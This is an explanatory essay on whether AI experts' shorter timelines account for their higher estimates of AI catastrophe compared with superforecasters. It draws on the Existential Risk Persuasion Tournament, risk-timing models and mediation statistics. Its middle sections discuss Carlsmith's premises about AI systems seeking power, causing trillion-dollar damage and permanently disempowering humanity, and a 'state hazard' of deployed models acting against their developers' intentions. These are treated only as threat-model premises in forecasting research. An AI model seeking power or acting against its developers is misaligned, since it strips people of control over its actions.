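# Whether AI timelines explain why AI experts give higher estimates of catastrophe

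## The difference to be explained and the proposed explanation

Estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a global catastrophe differ by large factors, partly along occupational lines. People who study or build AI systems tend to give higher probabilities than skilled generalist forecasters, who predict many kinds of events. One possible explanation is that the specialists expect very capable AI sooner, which would give it more years to do harm before the deadline set in a forecasting question. If this explains most of the difference, the two groups mainly disagree about how fast AI is progressing. If it explains little, they disagree about how dangerous such systems would be once they exist, and agreeing on timelines would not bring their estimates together.

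The figures that frame the question come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a group that studies forecasting methods, ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants spent about four months estimating the probability of disasters from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other sources. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results together with FRI, reports 80 superforecasters (generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions) and 89 experts. The tables in the same write-up count 88 superforecasters, so the two numbers are probably the wrong way round. Only 29 or 30 of the experts answered as AI specialists. The median answers on AI were these:

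| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

"AI catastrophe" means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. "AI extinction" means that AI kills everyone or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

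The AI experts' median for 2030 is about 35 times the superforecasters' on catastrophe and about 200 times on extinction. For 2100, the ratios fall to between five and six on catastrophe and about eight on extinction. A disagreement about timing would produce this narrowing, since a group that expects the same danger later starts with lower estimates and then catches up. But the narrowing is weak evidence of such a disagreement, because the 2030 answers go as low as one in a million. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, says in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that there is very little research on whether people forecast accurately at such low probabilities.

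Karger also pointed out that ratios and percentage points suit different purposes. Someone doing a cost-benefit analysis multiplies the probability by the size of the loss, so a tenfold ratio means a tenfold difference in expected damage. Someone who wants to keep the risk under a fixed ceiling, say 5%, cares about percentage points. The choice of measure also affects what it means to explain the gap. If some correction halved the experts' extinction estimate from 3% to 1.5% and left the superforecasters' at 0.38%, the gap in percentage points would shrink by more than half, but the experts' estimate would still be about four times as high as the superforecasters'.

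### Who took part and what FRI paid for

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his collaborators had identified the superforecasters in earlier tournaments by the accuracy of their answers over a year or two on subjects such as foreign elections, protests and the price of gold. Their record of accuracy covers a much shorter span than the 78 years to 2100, and is mostly in geopolitics and economics.

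The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) recruited the experts less strictly. It wrote to people in academic labs, companies and think tanks, asked professional contacts to pass the invitation on, and received about 500 applications. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publication record and work history, and a third person resolved disagreements, according to a passage of the full report that a reader quoted below FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Karger calls the result a convenience sample and thinks selection could have pushed the medians either way. The most worried specialists may have preferred to spend their time reducing the risks, while three superforecasters told Karger that they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong.

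About 42% of the experts, across all fields, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This matters a good deal for the timeline question because many people in that movement were worried about AI well before 2022. Belonging to it could lead someone both to work on AI and to give a high estimate of the danger, without the work itself having changed their mind.

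Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally looked at what other teams had predicted. They wrote out their reasons at each stage, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) gave cash prizes to those whose teammates rated their explanations most useful. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg et al., 2025), the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, reports that neither side materially changed the other's views. Some participants who commented on FRI's announcement blamed the format, which consisted of written threads among teammates who mostly knew each other only by username. The gap therefore persisted through months of exposure to the arguments, but the arguments may not have been fully aired.

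It is hard to pay people for accurate forecasts about 2100, because the answers won't be known for decades. For questions that would resolve by 2024 or 2030, FRI set money aside and promised bonuses under a scoring rule that rewards honest and accurate probabilities. For later dates it used reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a personal forecast and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and the payment depended only on the predictions about those groups. Karger and colleagues had tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, using short-run questions with checkable answers. People paid to predict superforecasters' answers did about as well as people paid for accuracy, and both did better than people with no incentive. It is unknown whether this result holds for questions about the end of the century. In any case, the headline medians come from the personal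 forecasts, which Karger told Rodriguez and Harris were not directly rewarded.

### The hypothesis and its rivals

The proposed explanation is that close technical engagement with AI leads a person to expect powerful systems sooner, which in turn leads them to give a higher probability of catastrophe by a given year. Technical engagement is how closely someone works with or studies AI systems. An AI timeline is a person's beliefs about when AI will reach a stated level of capability or impact, given as a date or as a probability by a date. Under this hypothesis, the timeline is a mediator, a variable through which one thing affects another.

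Timelines might explain all of the difference, in which case experts and superforecasters would give the same risk estimates if they assumed the same arrival date for powerful AI. Timelines might instead explain part of the difference, so that a smaller gap would remain, or almost none of it, so that the gap would stay about the same. They could also hide a difference in the opposite direction. Suppose that engineers feel sure powerful AI is coming soon but trust the available safeguards, while generalists doubt it will come this century but would be alarmed if it did. The engineers could report the higher overall risk, yet give the lower estimate once both groups assumed the same date.

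The discussions inside the tournament are consistent with any of these. According to Hadshar, the teams' arguments about AI centred on whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in the relevant period and whether it would have any plausible means of killing so many people. Only the first question is about timelines. The teams also discussed several others that are not, such as whether AI systems would have incentives to cause harm and whether people would hand them control of critical systems. Superforecasters who doubted the extinction figures often pointed to logistics, arguing that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would gain little by hunting them down. That objection applies equally whether the AI arrives in 2035 or in 2085.

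The estimates for nuclear war give a further reason for caution. Experts on nuclear risk put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at about 0.5%, and superforecasters put it at about 0.07%. The ratio is roughly seven, close to the ratio for AI, even though beliefs about when AI will arrive should matter little to estimates of nuclear risk. Perhaps specialists tend to rate the danger they study higher than generalists do. But the two groups gave nearly identical estimates, about 0.004%, for extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, where historical rates are available. The nuclear gap is also less than half a percentage point, while the AI gap is more than two and a half. A general tendency among specialists could therefore explain much of the ratio for AI and still leave most of the gap in percentage points unexplained.

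None of this directly shows which group is right. The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored 38 of the tournament's questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports nearly identical accuracy for superforecasters and for experts answering within their own fields. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Across four AI benchmarks, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. This supports the experts' view of how fast AI is progressing, but it does not vindicate their risk estimates, because participants' short-run accuracy was almost uncorrelated with the risk they expected by 2100.

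### Which timeline, and which disaster

The AI experts in the tournament did have shorter timelines than the superforecasters, but the size of the gap depends on which AI milestone they were forecasting. The main tournament asked about "advanced AI", a single system that could pass for human in a two-hour conversation with a judge trying to expose it, answer questions well across many fields, solve programming problems of the kind set in job interviews, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives a median date of 2046 for the AI experts and 2060 for the superforecasters, though only nine AI experts answered.

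A survey after the tournament asked about two more demanding milestones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, broadly, AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work people do. The survey defined it as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or AI that transforms the world to a comparable degree. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI with an economic impact like that of the Industrial Revolution, which the survey defined as a year in which world output exceeds the highest previous year's by more than 15%. The 23 AI experts who replied gave AGI a 20% chance by 2070 and TAI a 15% chance, while the superforecasters gave 13% and 3.8%. The two groups were fairly close on AGI, but the experts' estimate for TAI was about four times the superforecasters'. A study that measured timelines only by AGI would therefore have a smaller difference in timelines with which to explain the groups' different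 estimates of catastrophe.

The superforecasters' answers show how differences in question wording make figures from different studies inconsistent. As a group, they thought advanced AI was as likely as not by 2060, but gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. Both forecasts came from largely the same people within a few months of each other, but someone who saw them in separate studies would think they came from two groups with opposed views of AI.

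Some of the answers are inconsistent even when the questions describe the same event. In the follow-up survey, the AI experts' median for TAI by 2070 was 15%, but their median for a year of more than 15% growth by 2100 was 5%. The second question allows thirty more years for the event to happen, so its probability cannot be lower. Beliefs about timelines are evidently imprecise, and any attempt to hold them fixed will be imprecise too.

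Timeline estimates also go out of date. Superforecasters used to have longer timelines than experts, but in June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* put the median year for AGI, if it arrives at all, at 2047 among superforecasters and 2050 among experts.

Estimates of catastrophe differ in the outcomes they cover as well as in their dates. Many writers on the subject give probabilities of existential catastrophe, which means extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose 2020 book *The Precipice* popularised such estimates, defines it as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential" and put the chance from AI at 10% by 2120. That is 26 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, but some unknown part of the gap arises because Ord's estimate also covers futures in which billions of people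 survive with permanently ruined prospects, and because it runs for twenty more years.

### "AI expert" as a stand-in

The hypothesis is about how close people are to AI systems, but the tournament's analysts used a cruder measure, sorting people by publications and work history. An engineer who trains large models and a think-tank researcher who writes reports about them could both count as AI experts, although they differ greatly in how much they see of the technology. Most studies of the question also compare professions and do not measure how deeply people engage with frontier systems, the most capable models of the day.

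AI experts' opinions also vary widely. The fifth of AI experts who best predicted other participants' answers gave a median estimate of 0.24% for the chance of extinction by 2100, which is below the median for superforecasters as a whole. That group had five people, too few to support a conclusion. Still, FRI's sample included about thirty AI experts, so the 3% used to represent expert opinion in 2022 could have been quite different if FRI had invited other people.

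## How an arrival date enters a risk estimate

Two people could agree about everything to do with AI except when it will become very capable. Suppose one expects AGI in 2045 and the other in 2060, roughly the dates that the tournament's AI experts and superforecasters gave for "advanced AI". The person with the earlier date should give a higher probability that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100, but how much higher depends on when the danger occurs. It could come all at once when AGI arrives, build up over the years afterwards, or shrink the longer people have to prepare.

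### If the danger comes all at once

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) treats superintelligent AI, meaning AI much smarter than the best humans in practically every field, as a "step risk". This is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a danger that comes with a single event rather than building up over time. McAleese reasons that a superintelligent AI with harmful goals would cause a catastrophe soon after its creation, while one with good goals would be powerful enough to prevent any later catastrophe.

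If AGI is like this, the forecast for 2100 is a simple product:

P(catastrophe by 2100) = P(AGI by 2100) × P(catastrophe given AGI)

Suppose both people put the risk on arrival at 5%. If they were certain of their dates, both would answer 5%, because 2045 and 2060 are both well before 2100. In practice they would be unsure. The person who expects AGI in 2045 might give it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the person who expects it in 2060 might say 80%. Their estimates of catastrophe would then be 4.5% and 4%. However uncertain they are, one estimate cannot be more than twice the other, because someone whose median date is 2060 gives AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2100, and nobody can give it more than 100%.

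A larger ratio is possible only if one of them doubts that AGI will arrive this century at all, as some forecasters do. The tournament's two groups differed about fourfold on the chance of transformative AI by 2070, which would be enough to produce a fourfold difference in their estimates of risk by that year. So when the danger comes all at once, a forecaster's median date matters much less than the probability they give to AGI not arriving before the deadline.

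### If the danger builds up after arrival

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, distinguish extinction immediately after AI takes control of key decisions from extinction at some later date. Later extinction could result from a chance event, or from the AI acting on something it has learned or a new ability it has gained. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses the term "state hazard" for a similar danger, which is that the longer a model is in use, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions.

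An earlier arrival means more years of exposure before 2100. If the risk is *h* in each year after arrival, the chance of a catastrophe within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. At 0.1% a year, someone who expects AGI in 2045 counts 55 years and gets about 5.4%, while someone who expects it in 2060 counts 40 years and gets about 3.9%. The first estimate is only about 1.4 times the second. A higher yearly risk makes this ratio smaller because both estimates approach 100%. At 5% a year, they are 94% and 87%.

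The gap between the two people's estimates depends heavily on the deadline. For a forecast that ends in 2065, they count 20 and 5 years of exposure, so their estimates differ fourfold. The tournament's ratios also shrank with later deadlines, but the ratio for extinction by 2100 was still about eight. For exposure alone to produce that ratio, if one forecaster expects AGI in 2045, the other would have to expect it in about 2093.

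### If preparation reduces the danger

The remaining possibility is that AGI is less dangerous the later it comes, because people will have had longer to learn how to control it. Bostrom (2026) models this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where the probability that a launch ends in catastrophe falls as safety research advances.

A difference in arrival dates can produce a large gap between risk estimates, but only if the risk falls quickly with delay. If the risk halves every five years, a 15-year delay cuts it to an eighth. The tournament's medians for extinction by 2100, 3% and 0.38%, also differ by a factor of about eight. If the risk halves every ten years, the same delay cuts it by a factor of 2.8, and if it halves every twenty years, by a factor of 1.7.

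Halving every five years means removing about 13% of the remaining risk every year for decades. At that rate, if the risk is 3% for AGI that arrives in 2045, it must be 6% for 2040, 12% for 2035, 24% for 2030 and 48% for 2025. Anyone who explains the whole extinction gap this way has to believe that AGI built in 2025 would have had about an even chance of killing everyone.

McAleese does start from a figure that high, guessing that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. But McAleese expects the risk to fall steadily by about one percentage point a year, so that the problem takes about 50 years to solve. The risk is then 27% for arrival in 2045 and 12% for arrival in 2060, a gap of 15 percentage points but a ratio of just over two. With a steady decline, the ratio is large only when the later date is close to the year the risk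 reaches zero. For example, the risk would be 17% for arrival in 2055 and 2% for arrival in 2070. McAleese calls these estimates very uncertain and claims only that they are correct to within a factor of ten.

All of these figures are calculated as if the two dates were certain, which exaggerates the effect. In the example where the risk halves every five years, each person might also give a 10% chance to AGI arriving in 2035, when the risk would be 12%. That possibility contributes 1.2 percentage points to each estimate. The estimates become about 3.9% and 1.5%, and the ratio between them drops from eight to about two and a half. The ratio would stay at eight only if the second person's whole range of possible dates, including the earliest ones, were 15 years later than the first person's.

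A 15-year difference in arrival dates can therefore explain a large ratio between two people's risk estimates for 2100 only if both think preparation works very quickly. Researchers can check whether forecasters believe this by asking for risk estimates under different assumptions about the pace of AI progress, as the Forecasting Research Institute did for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* in 2026.

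### Does preparation work that quickly?

AI might be safer if it arrives later. AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. More people work on it than before, and McAleese expects their number to keep growing as the problem comes to seem more urgent. More researchers can work on separate parts of the problem at once. AI models may also become easier to make safe as they get better at understanding instructions, and they can help with the research.

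Gan measures safety knowledge by how many times it halves the hazard. In a scenario fitted to the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, one halving takes 2.9 months if a laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety research. At that pace, 15 years would be far more than enough. However, the scenario's laboratory normally gives safety research only 5% of its computing power. The scenario also begins when AI can already do all software engineering, so it has little bearing on the decades before that. The rate itself comes from people's judgments, and Gan points out that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the hazard.

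Institutions also need time to respond to "warning shots", which Carlsmith (2021) describes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* as early failures that alert people to a problem before it becomes catastrophic. These could lead companies to recall products and governments to pass laws or make international agreements. The earlier such failures happen relative to the arrival of highly capable systems, the more time people have to respond. But extra time helps little if the people who could act have strong reasons not to. Carlsmith doubts that warnings would be enough, and compares the problem to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began to pay attention at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and the problem was still getting worse in 2021.

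Early research may also do little to reduce the risk. Alignment researchers often need to experiment on the kind of system they hope to make safe, and decades in advance they may choose the wrong kind. McAleese expects their work to become more relevant as superintelligence gets closer. If most of the useful work happens in the last five years before AGI arrives, the person who expects it in 2060 and the person who expects it in 2045 both count on the same five years of useful work, and the additional 15 years reduce the risk only slightly. Diminishing returns would have a similar effect, because if researchers solve the easier problems first, the risk could fall steeply in the 2020s and 2030s but slowly during the extra years after 2045.

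Delay could even make AGI more dangerous. As computer hardware gets cheaper, more organisations can afford to build powerful AI, including some that can't afford a safety team. McAleese thinks that this would worsen competition and make coordination harder, and that in the worst case anyone could build a superintelligence on a personal computer. Bostrom also warns that a deliberate pause could do more harm than good if it is badly implemented.

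A further objection is that risks from other sources accumulate before advanced AI arrives. Using Ord's estimates, McAleese calculates that natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage add only about 0.003% a year to existential risk, far less than the one percentage point a year that alignment research might remove. Other new technologies, such as engineered pathogens, are more serious. Their combined risk this century is about 8%, close to Ord's 10% for AI. This is a good reason not to assume that delay would make humanity safer overall, but it has little bearing on forecasts of AI catastrophe, which do not include deaths from an engineered pandemic. Other dangers affect these forecasts indirectly. For instance, a war between great powers might end cooperation on AI safety and encourage reckless development.

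These objections do not rule out a steep preparation effect, but they make it hard to assume one. Forecasters may also disagree about the effect itself, whatever arrival dates they expect.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy estimates the risk in a way that shows where the timeline enters. The report considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make plans to pursue objectives and understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith set out six premises leading from the creation of such systems to an existential catastrophe by 2070, and gave each a probability assuming the earlier ones were true.

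Only the first of Carlsmith's six premises is about timelines. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that building these systems would be possible and affordable by 2070. The next three probabilities were 80% for strong incentives to build them, 40% for safe versions being much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use, and 65% for some of them seeking power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage. Carlsmith then gave 40% for this leading to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans, and 95% for that being an existential catastrophe. The product of the six probabilities is about 5%.

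If the first premise, on timelines, were certain, Carlsmith's estimate would rise only to about 8%. If that premise were given only 10% and the others stayed the same, the estimate would fall to 0.8%. Carlsmith also tried a shorter version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. Certainty about the timeline would raise that to 7%. Long timelines can therefore make an estimate very low, but short ones cannot raise it much once a person already thinks arrival is likely.

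This calculation keeps the other five probabilities fixed, so it assumes that the arrival date doesn't affect how dangerous the systems are. If having more time to prepare makes a large difference, earlier arrival would also raise the probability of the third premise, about the difficulty of building safe systems, and perhaps of the fourth and fifth. Carlsmith notes that 50 years is a long time to make progress on alignment, but also that the main arguments don't depend on these systems arriving in any particular period.

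The 5% estimate is unstable. Using low and high values for each premise, Carlsmith got results from about 1% to about 40%, and reported that the central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood and on which considerations were salient. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%. A change of mind about timelines alone would hardly explain this, since certainty about the timeline would have raised the 5% only to about 8%.

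### What others made of the same premises

Twelve reviewers of the report gave their own probabilities. In September 2022, Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, also collected estimates from 21 of them working alone. They later discussed the questions as a team with some others, and the group gave final answers in May 2023. The table shows medians, with ranges in brackets. The reviewer Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, divided the argument differently, so his answers count only towards the first and last rows.

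| Premise (each assumes those above it) | Carlsmith, 2021 | Reviewers | Superforecasters, 2022 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 70% (10% to over 99%) | 67.5% (5% to 91.5%) | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% (20% to 90%) | 85% (20% to 100%) | 90% |
| Safe versions much harder to build | 40% | 57.5% (0.1% to 80%) | 50% (5% to 100%) | 58% |
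| Power-seeking causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 65% (10% to 95%) | 30% (0.001% to 100%) | 25% |
| Nearly all humans permanently disempowered | 40% | 50% (under 1% to 95%) | 13.5% (about 0% to 70%) | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% (under 0.1% to 98%) | 76.5% (0.1% to 100%) | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 2.75% (0.00002% to over 77%) | 0.3% (about 0% to 15%) | 1% |

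The superforecasters' final median for the timeline premise was higher than Carlsmith's, but their overall estimate was a fifth as large. They were also more pessimistic about incentives and about the difficulty of building safe systems. Their probabilities for the first three premises multiply to about 42%, compared with 21% for Carlsmith. Their lower overall estimate comes entirely from the last three premises, where the product is about 0.5% for them and 25% for Carlsmith. They thought it much less likely that dangerous systems would do enormous damage, and less likely still that people would fail to stop them afterwards. Part of the difference is moral, because the final premise is about how bad it would be for AI systems to take humanity's place in charge of the future.

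The superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, a fifth of their overall estimate of 1%. Medians for separate questions need not multiply to the median for the whole, but splitting an estimate into many premises may also lower it. Carlsmith acknowledges that people are often reluctant to give any single premise a very high probability, so each added premise lowers the total, and that some catastrophes could happen even if some of the six premises were false.

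Timelines do little to explain the disagreements among the reviewers either. The two highest and two lowest overall estimates came from people who gave the timeline premise at least 75%. Soares gave it 85% and put the overall risk above 77%. The philosopher David Thorstad gave it 75% but put the overall risk at 0.00002%, mainly because he saw only a 0.1% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build and a 0.5% chance that power-seeking would lead to permanent disempowerment. Another philosopher, David Wallace, gave the timeline premise 10% but put the overall risk at 2%.

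Good Judgment labelled ten of its 21 superforecasters as AI experts, so they can be compared with the other eleven, who also had strong forecasting records. In 2022, the AI experts expected shorter timelines, giving the timeline premise a median probability of 75%, against 60% for the others. But their median estimate of overall risk was lower, at about 0.15%, against roughly 0.35% among the others who gave a definite number. The groups were tiny and opinions varied widely within each, so the lower risk figure may well be due to chance.

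The superforecasters also answered a question that didn't split the risk into premises, giving a 6% chance that, if AGI exists by 2070, loss of control over it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. If they had been certain of the timeline instead of 80% confident, their 1% estimate for the six premises would have risen only to 1.25%. The 6% and 1.25% aren't directly comparable, because the new question allowed another 130 years and concerned AGI, which they thought only 40% likely by 2070. But changing the question raised their estimate about sixfold, far more than certainty about the arrival date would have.

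## How to test whether timelines carry the difference

The tournament's AI experts and superforecasters differ in their timelines, but also in occupation, social circles and much else. Researchers can estimate how much of the gap in their risk estimates timelines explain by using mediation analysis, a set of statistical methods for studying how a cause produces its effect. Imai, Keele and Tingley (2010), in *A General Approach to Causal Mediation Analysis*, illustrate it with a trial in which 1,801 unemployed workers either attended workshops on finding a job or received a booklet of tips. The workshops might reduce depression by making people more confident that they could find work, or they might help in some other way. Mediation analysis estimates how much of the workshops' effect comes from increased confidence and how much comes from everything else.

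For AI risk, the cause is technical engagement (X), the mediator is the timeline (M) and the outcome is the risk estimate (Y). The total effect is the whole change in risk estimates that engagement produces. The indirect effect is the part that runs through timelines. The direct effect is the part that runs through every other route, so its name is slightly misleading. For example, a job at an AI company might teach someone that current safety methods are weak, or surround them with worried colleagues. If their risk estimate rises as a result but their timeline stays the same, the rise is part of the direct effect.

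### Fitting straight lines

The psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny popularised the standard version of the method in 1986. It uses regression, which finds the straight-line relationship that best fits the data. If a higher M means that a person expects AGI sooner, the equations are:

M = i₁ + aX + e₁

Y = i₂ + c′X + bM + e₂

Y = i₃ + cX + e₃

The *i* terms are starting values, and the *e* terms stand for everything else that makes individuals differ. *a* is how much sooner engaged people expect AGI, and *b* is how much the risk estimate rises with each step towards an earlier date, among people with the same engagement. Their product, *ab*, is the indirect effect. The direct effect, *c′*, is the difference engagement makes to the risk estimate among people with the same timeline. The total effect is the sum of the two, *c* = *c′* + *ab*.

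Suppose AI specialists expect AGI ten years sooner than generalists, and each year sooner is associated with a risk estimate 0.3 percentage points higher. The indirect effect through timelines is then three points. If the specialists' estimates are five points higher overall, timelines account for 60% of the gap, leaving two points unexplained.

*Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) shows that Baron and Kenny's first step, checking that there is a total effect to explain, is unnecessary because direct and indirect effects can cancel out. For instance, engineers could give the same risk estimates as generalists if expecting AGI soon raises their estimates and trusting the safeguards lowers them by the same amount.

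A straight line fits risk estimates poorly, though, because a ten-year change in someone's expected date for AGI can matter much more when that date is near the forecast's deadline than when it is decades earlier. A single value of *b* averages over these cases.

### Swapping timelines

Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, defines the effects without assuming straight lines. The definitions rely on counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened under different circumstances. Let M(1) be the timeline a person would have as an AI specialist and M(0) the timeline the same person would have as a generalist. Y(1, M(0)) is then the risk estimate they would give as a specialist who somehow kept the generalist's timeline. The effects are:

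Total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

Natural direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

Natural indirect effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

The natural direct effect is the change in a generalist's estimate if they become a specialist but keep their old timeline. The natural indirect effect is the change if they remain a generalist but adopt the timeline they would have formed as a specialist.

Nobody can observe either of these mixtures in a single person, so researchers estimate averages from different people. Under assumptions discussed below, Pearl's formulas are:

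Average natural direct effect = Σ [E(Y | 1, m) − E(Y | 0, m)] × P(m | 0)

Average natural indirect effect = Σ E(Y | 0, m) × [P(m | 1) − P(m | 0)]

Here E(Y | 0, m) is the average risk estimate among generalists with timeline *m*, P(m | 1) is the share of specialists who have that timeline, and Σ sums over all timelines. Pearl applies the formulas to sex discrimination in hiring, where the indirect effect is how much men's chances of being hired would change if they had women's qualifications. For AI risk, it is how much generalists' estimates would change if they had the specialists' timelines.

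An invented example with only two timelines shows how this works:

| Group | Share expecting AGI by 2050 | Their average risk estimate | Share expecting it later | Their average risk estimate | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalists | 20% | 4% | 80% | 1% | 1.6% |
| Specialists | 60% | 12% | 40% | 3% | 8.4% |

The gap between the group averages is 6.8 percentage points. If the generalists had the specialists' timelines, 60% of them would give an average estimate of 4% and the other 40% an average of 1%. Their overall average would rise to 2.8%, closing 1.2 points, or 18%, of the gap. But if the specialists had the generalists' timelines, their average would fall from 8.4% to 4.8%, closing 3.6 points, or 53%, of the gap.

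The two answers differ because the specialists in this example respond more strongly to dates. Expecting AGI by 2050 goes with nine extra points of risk among specialists and only three among generalists. Statisticians call this an interaction between engagement and timelines. A regression can allow for it with an extra term:

Y = i₂ + c′X + bM + kXM + e₂

The indirect effect is then *ab* with the generalists' responses and *a(b + k)* with the specialists'. In the example, *a* is 0.4, because the share expecting AGI by 2050 is 40 percentage points higher among specialists, *b* is 3, and *k* is 6. If the two groups were the same size, a regression without the extra term would put timelines' share of the gap at 39%, which is wrong for both swaps.

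The 18% is the figure to use for judging how much superforecasters' estimates would rise if they came to share the experts' timelines, and the 53% is the one for judging how much of the experts' concern depends on their early dates. A study that reports a single share should specify which group's timelines it replaced.

Part of the discrepancy comes from measuring the gap in percentage points. Among people with the same timeline, specialists' estimates are three times generalists'. Giving either group the specialists' timelines instead of the generalists' multiplies its average estimate by 1.75. The full ratio between the groups is therefore 3 × 1.75 = 5.25. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that direct and indirect effects multiply when expressed as ratios. On a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios are equal distances, timelines account for 34% of the gap in both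 swaps.

The same answers can therefore support a claim that timelines explain 18%, 34% or 53% of the difference. In a small sample, a single answer can also noticeably change the average. If one expert in a group of 30 answers 60%, that answer adds two points to the group's average. The tournament's headline figures avoid this problem because they are medians, but Pearl's formulas split a difference between averages into parts and don't apply directly to medians.

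### Comparing people or asking them to suppose

Researchers can hold timelines fixed by comparing people who already share the same one. For example, they could compare the risk estimates of AI experts and superforecasters who all expect AGI around 2050. A regression that includes timelines makes this kind of comparison across all dates at once. This approach uses beliefs that people actually hold, but it removes only the difference in timelines, so the groups may still differ in profession, politics, temperament and whom they spend time with.

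Matching people by the date they expect AGI also selects unusual ones. In 2022, a superforecaster who expected AGI by 2035 was far from the group's general view, and may have formed that expectation by reading the same writers as the AI experts. That person's risk estimate is a doubtful guide to what other superforecasters would say if they changed their timelines. Two people with the same median date can also disagree about the chance of AGI within ten years, and most of the danger may come from AGI arriving that soon.

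The alternative is to ask for conditional forecasts, as the Forecasting Research Institute did after its tournament. Everyone supposes that AGI arrives at a certain time and estimates the risk on that basis. Each participant can answer for several dates, or with and without the supposition. Their general pessimism, social circle and habits with small probabilities affect all their answers, so the difference between those answers is a cleaner measure of how much the date matters to them.

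Comparing the groups does not remove the effect of lasting traits such as pessimism. If AI experts are more pessimistic people, their estimates of catastrophe will be higher whatever date they suppose. A gap that remains when everyone supposes the same date could come from technical knowledge or from any other lasting difference between the groups.

Conditional forecasts make the swapping of timelines much simpler. The invented table could equally describe the beliefs of two individuals, one of whom gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2050, with a 4% risk of catastrophe if it does and 1% if it doesn't. The rules of probability then fix that person's overall estimate:

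P(catastrophe) = Σ P(date) × P(catastrophe | date)

A researcher can replace one person's timeline probabilities with another person's and recalculate the first person's estimate of catastrophe, without knowing how either of them formed their beliefs. This only works if each person's answers are consistent with one another, and the AI experts' median answers about explosive economic growth were not.

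The wording of the supposition matters too. When asked to suppose that AGI arrives "by 2070", an expert may imagine it arriving in the 2030s and a superforecaster in the 2060s, so some of the difference in timelines remains. A narrower period, such as 2045 to 2050, would remove more of it.

Even when a question specifies a narrow period for AGI's arrival, people have to imagine how it came to arrive then. A superforecaster who thinks AGI by 2040 is very unlikely might picture a reckless wartime programme, because they wouldn't expect ordinary events to produce it so soon. An AI expert asked the same question might picture the next few generations of current models, and so would be estimating the risk under quite different circumstances. Imai, Keele and Yamamoto note that the usual definitions in mediation analysis assume the outcome depends on the mediator's value and not on how it came about.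 That assumption is doubtful here, since someone who truly comes to believe that AGI is ten years away may be more alarmed than someone who supposes it for a survey.

An experiment could try to actually change forecasters' timelines. Spencer, Zanna and Fong (2005) argue in *Establishing a causal chain* that a series of experiments is better than a statistical mediation analysis when psychologists can easily manipulate and measure the process they are studying. Researchers could show a random half of a group of forecasters strong evidence that AGI is close, and check whether their risk estimates rise more than the other half's. It would be hard to find evidence that bears only on timing. News that an AI system had broken into computer networks, for instance, would suggest both that powerful AI is nearer and that it is dangerous.

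### Common causes

Comparisons between people show cause and effect only if certain conditions hold. Imai and colleagues state them as follows, where C stands for characteristics that people had before they became engaged with AI, and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of":

{Y(x′, m), M(x)} ⊥ X | C

Y(x′, m) ⊥ M(x) | X = x, C

The first line requires that becoming an AI specialist is effectively random among people with the same background. The second requires that expecting AGI early is effectively random among people with the same background and engagement. Anything else that affects both timelines and risk estimates would violate the second condition.

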